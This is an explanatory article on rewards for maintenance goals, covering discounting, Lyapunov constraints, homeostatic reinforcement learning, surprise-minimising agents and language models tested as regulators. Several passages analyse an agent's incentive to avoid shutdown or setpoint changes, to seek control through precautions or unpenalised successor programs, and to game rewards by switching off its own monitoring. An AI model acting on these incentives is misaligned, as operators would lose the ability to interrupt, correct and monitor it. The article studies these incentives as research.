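Detaching the plasma is an achievement goal, which is finished once reached, while keeping it detached is a maintenance goal, which the controller can fail at any later moment. Research on agent programming also distinguishes reactive from proactive maintenance. In reactive maintenance, an agent acts only after the condition has failed, as when a server agent restarts a crashed database. In proactive maintenance, the agent acts because it expects a failure, such as by clearing a disk before it fills up.

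Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define such goals more exactly. Let T be a set of acceptable states. An agent may be required to remain in T if it starts there, to reach T at some time, or to reach T and eventually remain there permanently. If it cannot remain in T, it can still be required to return whenever it leaves. They point out that a learning problem often formally ends when the agent reaches its goal, although a real robot arm may drift away again afterward.

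Computer scientists divide such requirements into safety and liveness properties, a distinction Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, as in "the server never loses a customer's data." A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "every crashed service is eventually restarted." A system that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. There is no definite moment at which a system violates a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later.

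"Remain in T" is a safety property. "Reach T and remain there" is a liveness property, because it allows any finite period outside T first. An owner who wants a server to recover quickly and then stay up therefore also has to specify a deadline. An idle agent satisfies many safety properties, such as "never delete a file", so a robot that stands still would satisfy a specification made up only of prohibitions.

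### Whether a discounted reward can express "always"

Suppose an owner wants the policy with the highest chance of never losing data. The obvious reward is a penalty for the first loss and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a loss at step 500 counts only 0.0066 times as much as an immediate one. A penalty of 100 points shrinks to 0.66, so an agent will accept that loss in exchange for 1 point now. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000, the agent will still make the same trade when the loss is somewhat further off.

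Discounting matters less when the agent can still prevent the loss later. An agent that doesn't clear a disk today can clear it tomorrow, and as the disk fills up, the outage gets close enough to affect the agent's choice. Discounting is harmful when the agent can't undo an early choice, such as deleting the only backup to free some space when the original disk will fail 500 steps later.

Discounting can also make an agent prefer certain failure to a small risk of failure. Suppose one policy is sure to lose data at step 500, while another has a 2% chance of losing it immediately and is safe after that. If the penalty for losing data is 1 and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.0066 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. With γ at 0.999, the penalties are 0.61 and 0.02 and the agent chooses correctly, but it would choose wrongly again if the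 certain loss came at step 5,000. In any finite environment, some γ close enough to 1 gives the right answer, but how close depends on the probabilities of events in that environment, which a learner does not know in advance.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rajeev Alur and colleagues proved that some kinds of translation from logical specifications to rewards are impossible without knowing those probabilities. They also proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour for safety specifications within a fixed number of mistakes. This second result does not depend on discounting. Suppose one way of storing data never fails and another fails once in a million steps. Over an unlimited time, the first has a 100% chance of never losing data and the second has a 0% chance, yet an agent could watch both for a long time and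 see no difference.

Rewards based only on the present state and action also cannot always enforce consistency. Suppose an owner is happy for all traffic to go through machine A, day and night, or for all of it to go through machine B, but does not want it to switch. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then A and B must be equally good by day and equally good by night, so a policy that switches every evening is optimal too. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are tasks of this kind that no such reward can capture. In this case, a designer can solve the problem by recording in the state which machine the agent used last and penalizing a switch.

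### Averages, constraints and Lyapunov functions

One remedy is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time. A loss at step 500 then counts as much as one at step 5. But a finite number of losses doesn't change the average, so this objective only rewards keeping a good state as much of the time as possible, which is weaker than "always". A designer can make the objective strict by giving 1 point per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards. The expected average then equals the probability of never violating the requirement, but after a first violation the agent gains nothing by repairing the damage.

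Another approach is to make the requirement a constraint instead of part of the reward. In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected discounted cost of violations within a budget. If the budget is zero, discounting no longer matters, because even a violation a thousand steps away would add to the cost. But a zero budget is impossible to meet wherever accidents can happen regardless of what the agent does. With a budget of 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the agent may plan a guaranteed violation at any time after step 458.

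Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward and raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the budget, so they permit violations during training. Others correct each action before the agent carries it out. Glossop tested a correction layer of this kind on pole balancing, with one limit on the pole's angle and another on the cart's position. The layer could enforce only one limit at a time, and the agent sometimes broke the other.

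Lyapunov functions, a standard tool of control theory, can give guarantees during training as well. In Perkins and Barto's method, the designer chooses a function L that assigns a number to each state and is positive everywhere outside the acceptable set T. The designer then permits only actions that are certain either to bring the system into T or to lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ. Suppose that L is the number of services that are down, and that every permitted action restores at least one. With four down, the server must be healthy within four steps, because otherwise L would have fallen to 0 outside T, where it has to be positive.

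The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so the guarantee holds for any reward, even if the agent is untrained or acts at random. The guarantee does not cover what happens inside T, so to keep the server healthy the designer must also remove the actions that would take it out of T. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable L may be hard to find and that the restriction may exclude better policies. They also prove a version for systems subject to chance. If L has an upper limit and each step has at least some fixed probability of lowering it by Δ, the system will eventually enter T with probability 1, but it is not guaranteed to do so by any particular time.

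The agent's value estimates could in principle serve as L. If every step outside the goal has a positive cost c, and there is no discounting, the expected future cost V under the best policy falls by c at each step, so V′ = V − c. With discounting, the relation becomes V′ = (V − c)/γ, and V can rise when the present cost is small and larger costs come later.

Learned estimates contain errors, so *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) pairs the learning agent with a conventional controller already known to stabilise the system. At each step, the algorithm tries to lower its cost estimate by at least a fixed amount from its value at the last success. If it can't, the conventional controller acts instead. Because the estimate must stay positive, an algorithm that starts with an estimate of 10 and must lower it by at least 0.1 each time can succeed at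 most about a hundred times. After that, the conventional controller takes over permanently. The proof of stability relies on this handover, so the guarantee that the system stays near its goal comes from the conventional controller.

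## Reward for keeping variables near a target

Animals also keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow bounds, which biologists call homeostasis. They do much of this through behaviour, such as looking for food or moving into the shade. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a meal is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. Designers can use the same rule to reward artificial agents, an approach known as homeostatic reinforcement learning. The designer chooses the variables the agent has to regulate and gives each one a setpoint. Others have since trained simulated animals this way, and some writers on AI safety think advanced AI systems should have goals of this kind.

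### What a meal is worth

Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as

D = (x₁ⁿ + x₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where x₁ is the size of the first variable's deviation from its setpoint, x₂ that of the second, and so on. If n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m and m larger than 1, because several features of animal behaviour then follow.

With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive of an agent with a single need is the square of its deviation. A meal of 2 units earns 100 − 64 = 36 points for an agent that is 10 units short. It earns 4 points for an agent that is 2 units short, and nothing for one that is 1 unit short, because that agent ends up 1 unit over. An agent that is already full loses 4 points by eating. With straight-line distance, overeating would still cost points, but the meal would be worth 2 points to a very hungry agent and 2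 points to a slightly hungry one. (Starving first to make the meal worth more does not pay, for the same reason that breaking and repairing the server did not.)

A larger meal earns more reward only until it brings the agent to its target, after which the reward falls. An agent that is 10 units short earns 100 points from a meal of 10 units and nothing from a meal of 20, and it loses 125 points from a meal of 25. Keramati and Gutkin propose this inverted U as a test of their theory, because in earlier models reward grew in proportion to meal size.

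The exponents also make one need reduce the reward for meeting another. If an agent is 4 units short of food and lacks nothing else, a meal of 2 units earns it 12 points. If it is also 8 units short of water, the same meal lowers its drive only from 65.97 to 64.12 and earns about 1.8. Animals behave similarly: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. If m is 1, the needs add up and this effect disappears.

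An agent with a squared drive also avoids risk. It loses 1 point per step for a constant deviation of 1 unit, but an average of 10 points per step for a deviation of 10 units on one step in ten, even though the average deviation is the same. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to prefer the steadier of two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average. Unlike a simple point per healthy minute, a reward of this form therefore favours small fluctuations over rare large ones.

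A small addition to this kind of reward can keep an agent from settling at its target. To model binge eating, Keramati and Gutkin gave very palatable food a fixed bonus that did not depend on hunger. Simulated agents that started 50 units below the setpoint and had only normal food settled at the setpoint. Those with palatable food of the same nutritional content settled above it and ate more in total.

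An animal can't learn from experience that a fatal body temperature is bad for it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the setpoint with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down at each of 1,500 steps. On average the agents converged on the setpoint, and none strayed more than 61 units from it. The agents lost points for each step away from the setpoint, so they learned to turn back before they got far. This protection depends on small, reversible steps, but a server agent's commands are often large or irreversible.

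### Acting before a disturbance

Ethanol lowers body temperature. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin set out to explain, researchers injected animals with ethanol once a day, each time after a distinctive cue. The animals' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to raise their temperature in response to the cue, before any drop occurred.

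Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with agents that saw the cue and could either start a warming response or do nothing. The simulated ethanol arrived an hour later whichever they chose. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the reductions in drive over the next 24 hours, with increases in drive counting as losses. The agents gradually learned to choose the warming response, and their temperature fell less. When the cue came without ethanol, the response pushed their temperature above the setpoint, as in the animals.

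A simplified case shows why acting early helps. Suppose the ethanol lowers temperature by 2 degrees, and the warming response raises it by 1 degree, starting an hour before the ethanol takes effect. An agent that responds is 1 degree too warm for an hour, then 1 degree too cold for an hour. An agent that waits is at the target temperature for the first hour, then 2 degrees too cold for the second. With a squared drive and γ at 0.9 per hour, the discounted deviations add up to 1.9 for responding and 3.6 for waiting. With straight-line distance, they would add up to 1.9 and 1.8, so waiting would be slightly better.

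A thermostat that reacts only to present deviations would do nothing at the cue, but a homeostatic agent temporarily leaves its setpoint to reduce the total deviation. Yoshida and colleagues compare this with a fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to bring its immune signals back to normal. Similarly, an agent maintaining a server might restart a healthy database on a quiet night because it expects a heavy load in the morning. An agent rewarded for stability can therefore be expected to intervene even when nothing is visibly wrong, and if its forecast is mistaken, it causes a disturbance where there would have been none.

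### Artificial agents with needs

In the original theory, the agent's internal state doesn't change while the agent does nothing. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues point out that such an agent only has to reach its setpoint once and can then stop acting forever. They gave their simulated agents bodies that get tired and constantly use up resources. The agents had to learn how these bodies worked while exploring their surroundings, and they learned to behave in ways that helped them survive.

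Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. It lived in a walled field with red and blue food balls and had to regulate a red and a blue nutrient. The reward was 100 times the reduction in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and their setpoint, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting over. No term rewarded walking or finding food. An animal that started at its setpoint and stood still would have starved in about five and a half minutes of simulated time, so it had to learn to walk to keep its nutrient levels steady.

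The experiment tested what such an agent does when it cannot meet both targets. Biologists test this by giving animals a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients. Some species get as close as possible to their overall target, some eat until the surplus of one nutrient equals the shortage of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. Yoshida and colleagues modelled these three patterns by changing how the simulated body processed nutrients. They also shifted the agent's long-term diet by changing the weights of the two needs.

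The best intake depends on how the reward weights each nutrient's deviation from its target. Suppose an agent needs 10 units of each nutrient, and its only food contains twice as much blue as red. With equal weights, the agent minimises the sum of squared deviations by taking 12 units of blue and 6 of red. If the shortage of red counts four times as much, the best intake is 15 units of blue and 7.5 of red. The agent then takes 50% more blue than it needs, even though the reward penalises every unit of surplus.

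An agent that can be full will not necessarily leave the rest of the food for others. Yoshida and Man tested this in an experiment modelled on food sharing in monkeys. One agent had access to food and chose at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy fell to low with a 10% chance per step unless the agent received food. The agent with the food rarely shared, even when it could observe that its partner was hungry. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own.

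The same happened in more complicated settings. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions and infer its partner's hunger from outward signs. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed the inferred hunger, and for more than 2,100 when that hunger was part of the agent's own drive. So an upper limit on how much an agent seeks does not make it help others. For others to benefit, their needs must be among the variables it regulates.

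### The safety case for bounded targets

Pihlakas and the forum account Three Laws (2025) argue in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that advanced AI systems should have several targets of this kind. Their suggested reward subtracts a weighted squared deviation for each variable, so the highest possible score is zero, reached when every variable is at its setpoint. They contrast such an agent with the AI in a thought experiment that sacrifices everything else to make as many paperclips as it can. They argue that a homeostatic agent would gain nothing from excess, balance its goals against each other, rest once it had met them, and be easier to interrupt.

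The claim about excess is correct for the variables on the list. An agent that has to supply 100 paperclips loses points by supplying 101. But money, computing power and spare parts help an agent keep almost any variable near its target, and more of them usually helps more. Pihlakas and Three Laws accept that such instrumental goals can be unbounded. They propose diminishing returns for these goals, so that each further unit adds less reward. This makes other goals relatively more attractive as the agent accumulates resources, but accumulating more never lowers its reward.

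Rewards based on squared penalties also have no lower limit, although they do limit how much an agent can gain from good conditions. A deviation of 100 units lowers the reward by 10,000 points, so an agent whose variable is far out of range has a strong incentive to take drastic action. Anyone who can push the variable out of range can create that incentive.

The claim about balance has good mathematical support. Squaring penalizes one large deviation more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the agent attends first to whatever is furthest from its target. If the reward added up amounts of food and water instead, plenty of food could compensate for having no water. However, the balance depends on the weights and the units. For example, measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies its squared deviations by 3.24. The agent also balances only the variables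 the designer has listed. Pihlakas and Three Laws add that an agent should not try to correct every imbalance at once, because it would then spend its time running back and forth between food and water.

An agent that has delivered 100 paperclips can stop, since delivery is an achievement goal, but an agent that maintains a temperature or a server has to keep acting as long as the variable drifts. Laurencon and colleagues observed the same about bodies. If the reward penalizes the squared deviation but not effort, the agent will also correct every deviation it can detect, however small. It will rest between corrections only if the designer penalizes acting or allows some deviation without penalty.

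The argument is weakest when the agent can be interrupted. Suppose a variable drifts from its target by 1 unit per step when nobody regulates it. If the owner switches the agent off for ten steps, the squared deviations add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 100 = 385. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off, unless somebody else will regulate the variable in the meantime. The more the variable depends on the agent, the stronger this reason is.

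Pihlakas and Three Laws reply that a homeostatic agent has little reason to plan far ahead because it assumes its setpoints may change. A short planning horizon would weaken the agent's incentive to prevent a future shutdown, but, like any low discount factor γ, it would equally weaken its incentive to prevent a future breakdown.

Changing the setpoint causes a related problem. Suppose an agent keeps a room at 20 degrees and its owner wants 25. If the agent judges the future by its present setpoint, it expects to lose 25 points for every step at 25 degrees, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The designer can avoid this by scoring each step against the setpoint in force at the time. But the agent then benefits whenever its owner chooses a setpoint that is easy to meet, and may try to influence that choice. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* includes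 this among its open challenges, since the details of how to make an agent neither resist nor cause changes to its targets remain to be worked out. The post also suggests giving the agent a goal of being agreeable to its operators. That could help because of the goal's content, not because the goal has an upper limit.

### Making sure that the target is met

The main objection to bounded targets is that an agent can never be certain it has met them. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It has counted 100, but it may have miscounted, or somebody may take one. It could count again, install a camera, post a guard and eventually build a fortress around the bin, and each step would make it slightly more likely that the bin holds exactly 100 and will continue to. The target limits the number of paperclips, but an agent that maximises its expected reward can always gain by raising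 the probability of success, which never quite reaches 1.

Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiment contains a very simple example. An agent with high energy could not increase it by eating. But if it passed the food on, it had a 10% chance of low energy at the next step, and if it ate, it had none. Eating at every step was therefore the best policy for an agent that cared only about its own energy, and the trained agents did almost exactly this. The agent was full and still took all the food as insurance. (Energy had only two levels here, so the agent could not eat too much. A penalty for surplus would have made the insurance more expensive.)

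One reply is to allow a tolerance band, such as any number of paperclips between 90 and 110. The agent then has no reason to guard against a single missing paperclip, and it needs far fewer precautions to be nearly certain of success. A band also helps ordinary controllers, which otherwise waste effort on tiny corrections. However, the agent can still increase the probability that the number stays within the band, so its incentive to take precautions weakens but does not disappear.

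A penalty for effort gives the agent a reason to stop taking precautions. Suppose failure loses 1 point and has a probability of 1%, and each precaution cuts this probability to a tenth but carries a penalty of 0.005 points. The first precaution gains the agent 0.009 points before the penalty, so it takes it. The second would gain only 0.0009, so it stops. If failure instead loses 100 points, because the error would persist and γ is 0.99, the agent stops after three precautions. When precautions work this well, the agent takes only a few more even if failure becomes much worse.

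This argument holds only if the agent is penalized for all the work it sets in motion. An agent penalized for effort might write a second program that pursues the same target without that penalty, and let it build the fortress. The first agent would then be penalized only for the small effort of writing the program. A defender of bounded targets can answer that the agent should be accountable for the programs it creates, and that a fortress would disturb other variables on its list. That is right if the reward penalizes delegated work and the list includes whatever the fortress would damage. But the designer then has to anticipate the side effects, which is the difficulty that bounded targets were supposed to reduce.

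The remaining reply is to limit the optimisation itself. An agent could accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. It would then have no need to build a fortress, but nothing would stop it, since a fortress is also good enough. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", proposed in 2016, instead picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the actions that a trusted source such as a human operator might take. If the operator would build a fortress once in a million choices, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. That is reassuring for a single decision, but a caretaker that makes a fresh choice every minute makes 100,000 choices in about 70 days, and over that many choices the limit allows an average of one fortress.

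The strength of the objection depends on the agent. The controllers and simulated animals described so far cannot do anything like building a fortress or writing a successor, so a target band and an effort penalty are enough for them. For an agent that can plan and write code, these measures reduce the incentive to seek control but do not remove it. The objection also assumes that the agent maximises expected reward, and training may or may not produce such an agent.

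### Language models as regulators

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would keep variables near a target in simple regulation tasks. They described each task in a prompt, without training the models, and ran it for 100 steps, with 10 trials per model. At every step, the model saw the full history of observations, actions and rewards, and had to answer with numbers only.

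In the simplest task, the model regulated one variable by deciding how many potatoes to eat. Eating raised the variable, which then changed by a random amount between −5 and +3 at each step. The model received one point for every potato and a penalty of ten times the deviation whenever the variable was more than 10 units from its target. Both models mostly kept the variable close to the target, including by eating nothing when it was too high.

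With two independent variables, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes drove one of them far beyond the target. The models could not lower a variable, so they could correct this only by adding nothing and waiting. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then kept adding to a variable that was already high, which ended 227 units above the target. In another, it added 15, 20, 25 and then 30 units, and kept raising the amount with few interruptions until it was adding 325 units in a single step. That variable ended 10,978 units above the target.

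The reward of one point per unit consumed resembles the bonus for palatable food in Keramati and Gutkin's simulation. It could explain why a model might prefer the upper end of the permitted range, but it cannot explain an overshoot of this size. Near the end of that trial, the model earned about 320 points per step for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for excess.

In another task, which had no upper targets, the model distributed up to 10 units per step between two stocks, and each unit added to a stock earned less than the one before. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the same stock from step 11 on, and the two stocks ended at 1,076 and 154. At the last step, adding 10 units to the smaller stock would have earned about 6.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the larger one. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the prompt improved performance but did not prevent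 such failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that these failures resemble those of an optimiser that pursues a single goal without limit. They also suggest that the models may have continued the patterns in their earlier answers. Their results fit the second explanation well. In one trial of the stock task, GPT-4o mini moved from an even split to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on to 0 and 10, where it stayed until the end. The doses of 15, 20 and 25 also look like a continued sequence. The experiment cannot distinguish a drive to maximise from a habit of repetition, although either would do the same damage to the owner of a server.

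The evidence has other limits. Both models are small and date from 2024, and most of the work took place in early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified failures by reading the logs by hand and reported no aggregate scores, so readers cannot tell how often each failure occurred. All three runaway trials they print for the two-target task come from GPT-4o mini. The prompts also ended by telling the model to optimise for the best rewards, which may have encouraged maximising.

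Above all, *BioBlue* tested models that read about a homeostatic reward, not models that had learned from one. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of small grid worlds on the same themes, where standard reinforcement learning agents can be compared with language models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say ongoing results there may indicate that the two kinds of agent share some weaknesses. Yoshida and colleagues' four-legged animals, however, learned to regulate two nutrients while also learning to walk, so two targets are not in themselves too difficult for a trained agent.

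## Reward for predictable states

The designer of a homeostatic reward has to choose the variables and their setpoints. *SMiRL*, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning" (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), avoids both choices by rewarding an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already been in. The method draws on the free-energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things survive by keeping their experience predictable. People, for example, build houses to reduce the effects of heat, cold and storms on them.

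The surprise of an event, in the technical sense used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to it. An event with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30.

### How the reward works

During each episode, the algorithm fits a probability model to the states the agent has visited so far in that episode. When the agent acts and reaches a new state s′, its reward is

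r = log p(s′)

where p is the model from before the step. The algorithm then adds s′ to its record and fits the model again. The expected loss of points over an episode is never smaller than the total entropy of the agent's states, a measure of how varied they are. An agent that earns more therefore lowers the ceiling on that variety.

The model can be crude. For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues modeled each square of the board separately, setting its probability of being filled to the share of past steps on which it had been filled. For a simulated robot, they used the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each measurement s. Up to a constant, each measurement then contributes −(log σ + (s − μ)²/2σ²) to the reward. If σ stayed fixed, this would be a homeostatic reward with the agent's own past average as the setpoint.

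Since the model keeps changing, the same state can earn different rewards at different times. The policy therefore receives the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, along with the state. This lets the agent accept more surprise at first to make its future more familiar. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. Suppose the robot has spent 20 steps outdoors and seen four kinds of weather equally often. Its model counts how often each state has occurred and adds one to each count so that no state has a probability of zero. The first step inside the shelter then has a probability of 1/25 and loses 3.2 points, compared with about 1.4 for another step outside. But the inside always looks the same, so its probability rises with each step there. By the eighth step indoors the loss is also down to 1.4, and after about twenty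 steps the robot's total loss is about the same as if it had stayed outside.

This reward does not depend on whether a state is good. If a server has been down for nine of the first ten minutes, the agent loses 0.11 points for another minute down and 2.30 for a healthy minute. The agent has a reason to repair the server only if a broken server behaves more erratically than a healthy one. It could also score well by switching off its own monitoring, because it would then see the same blank reading every minute.

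### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

Berseth and colleagues tested the method without any task reward, in settings that disrupt an agent that does nothing. They compared it with ICM and RND, two methods that reward novelty, and with agents trained on the actual task.

In Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the player does. After 3,000 rounds of training on a board 4 squares wide and 10 high, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching the agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. Clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same, whereas the novelty-seeking agents built ever more varied patterns and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents again did worse as training went on.

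SMiRL reduced a simulated humanoid robot's falls in three tests of balance. In the first, the robot started sliding towards a cliff. In the second, it stood on a treadmill that carried it backwards, and in the third, it stood on a pedestal while boxes hit it. The agents rewarded for novelty learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal, since there are many different ways to fall.

In the harder maze task, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape only through doors whose positions changed between episodes. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to find the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later. The two rewards can work together because the novelty bonus compares a state with everything seen during training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

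The effect of rewarding predictable states depends heavily on the setting. Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the agent's states under each method with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered entropy by 11.9, while the novelty seeker RND raised it by only 1.5 because the falling blocks already supply nearly all the disorder. In Berzerk, an Atari game, SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9 and RND raised it by 17.2. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because, when nothing happens unless the agent acts, the easiest way to avoid surprise is to do nothing.

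Even in the chosen settings, the agent could earn reward by ending episodes early. In Doom, it learned to end the episode as soon as possible because a new one began in a similar starting position, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it could quickly pile the pieces into a single tower and lose, so they cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue. The agent's success in learning Tetris without a task reward therefore depends on a rule that stopped it from ending the episode by losing. The robot results are more robust because SMiRL also reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal in episodes of fixed length.

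SMiRL may be more useful when added to a task reward. Adding it sped up learning substantially and reduced falls or deaths on the robot's walking task and in one of the Doom scenarios. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds it to the reward of an agent that sets energy prices, to keep people's daily energy use steady. This rewards the agent for keeping people's habits as they are, even if they want to change them.

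### Rewards for novelty and for learning

Novelty rewards reverse the sign and favor surprising states. A common version is r = −log p(s′ | s, a), the surprise of the new state given the previous state and the action. It encourages an agent to explore, but it has a well-known flaw called the noisy-TV problem. If a screen shows one of four equally likely labels at random at every step, an agent that knows this still cannot predict the next label, so it receives an average reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39 per step for as long as it watches. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that with such rewards, an agent still prefers to keep a random display running as the discount factor approaches 1, although it learns nothing about the world from the display.

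In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed, of rewarding the agent for learning progress instead. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines this reward as the log-probability of an observation under the updated model minus its log-probability under the old one. With a model that adds one to each count, the first label on the screen has a probability of 1/4 before the update and 2/5 after it, so the reward is 0.47. After 400 labels, 100 of each kind, the reward for the next one is about 0.007. If the screen had shown the same label 400 times, the reward for the next one would be almost zero, so the agent soon has little reason to keep watching either a noisy screen or an unchanging one.

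*Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that both kinds of reward led to efficient exploration on several hard tasks, and that plain surprise was robust. In practice, it is difficult to distinguish what an agent has not yet learned from what cannot be predicted. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) makes another attempt at this by rewarding improvements in the agent's model rather than its prediction errors.

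Learning progress rewards an agent for gaining knowledge but gives it no reason to look after what it already understands. The agent earns reward from unfamiliar faults and not from a healthy server it understands well, so an agent with only this reward would do best to break the server in a new way each time. The formula also subtracts nothing for forgetting, so an agent that forgot and relearned the same fact would earn the reward again, as with the gains-only reward for repairs.

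### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Some methods combine rewards for minimising and maximising surprise. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues (2021) set a player that minimises surprise against one that maximises it, and Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained one agent to do both. Both methods alternate between the two aims at fixed intervals. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), the agent instead uses a simple learning algorithm to choose one of the two rewards before each episode. The algorithm's feedback is the percentage by which the entropy of the agent's states differs, in either direction, from that of an agent acting at random. A large difference is taken as a sign of control.

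In a static maze, the pure surprise minimiser stood still, while the maximiser found the goal. The minimiser did better on a field of randomly moving butterflies, where it caught them and so made the scene calmer, while the maximiser avoided them. The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris and on a large butterfly field, where it caught more than half of the butterflies. On a small field, it sought surprise and learned to avoid the butterflies. In *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, an agent trained on the task had about the same entropy as one acting at random, so controlling entropy helped little.

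The feedback signal is a problem for a caretaker because it rewards whichever percentage change in entropy is larger, whether up or down. Suppose random commands produce an entropy of 10 on a fragile server, and the agent can lower this to 4 (a 60% change) or raise it to 12 (20%), so the agent learns to keep the server calm. On a robust server, random commands might produce an entropy of only 2, which the agent can lower to 1 (50%) or raise to 6 (200%), so the agent learns to disturb the server. The quieter the server is to begin with, the more likely the agent is to choose disturbance.

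In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey (2026) objects that methods like these still treat seeking and avoiding surprise as two directions to choose between, and proposes a reward that has no such direction.

### The dark-room problem

The surprise minimiser that stands still in a maze is a small example of an old objection to Friston's theory. The argument runs as follows:

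1. An agent acts only to minimise its surprise over the long run.
2. An observation is less surprising the more probable it is.
3. In a dark, silent, empty room, every observation is like the one before, so each soon becomes almost certain.
4. The agent can enter such a room and stay there.

The agent will therefore enter the room and stay there. People and most other animals do not do this, so if the other premises are true, the first premise must be false for them.

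An agent that cares only about avoiding surprise could stay in a dark room and starve without failing at its goal, because its hunger would be easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein described the course of that hunger: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) give the standard reply, which denies the third premise. Surprise is always relative to a model, and an animal's model includes not only its recent sensations but also expectations of food, warmth and movement that come from evolution and its own development. An animal with these expectations finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while some cave-dwelling species expect darkness and stay.

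If an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.999 to being fed and 0.001 to starving, an hour of starvation has a surprise of 6.9. But if the model learned only from the current episode, as SMiRL's does, then after 99 hours of starvation out of 100, another would have a surprise of only 0.01. The reply therefore requires some expectations to persist despite the evidence. Furutanpey notes that a reward without preferences lacks such built-in expectations. SMiRL avoids the dark-room problem only because its designers chose environments without a dark room.

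In the 2012 paper, which is written as a dialogue, the information theorist Thornton argues that the reply leaves too much open. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, all minimising surprise, with a pink blob in view. One calculates probabilities from light and solid shapes, and crashes into a barrier trying to see the blob more sharply. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. If any behaviour minimises surprise under some model, the principle does not explain why a robot behaves one way rather than another. Clark and Friston answer that selection would favour the robot whose model suited its job.

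In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone argue that the reply is either false, because we do not really make predictions about how long we linger in rooms, or trivially true, because it can explain anything. By that reasoning, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty. They also ask why a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink should look for water when it could remove the error by revising the prediction. If the prediction cannot change, it is hard to explain why some people fast or go on hunger strike.

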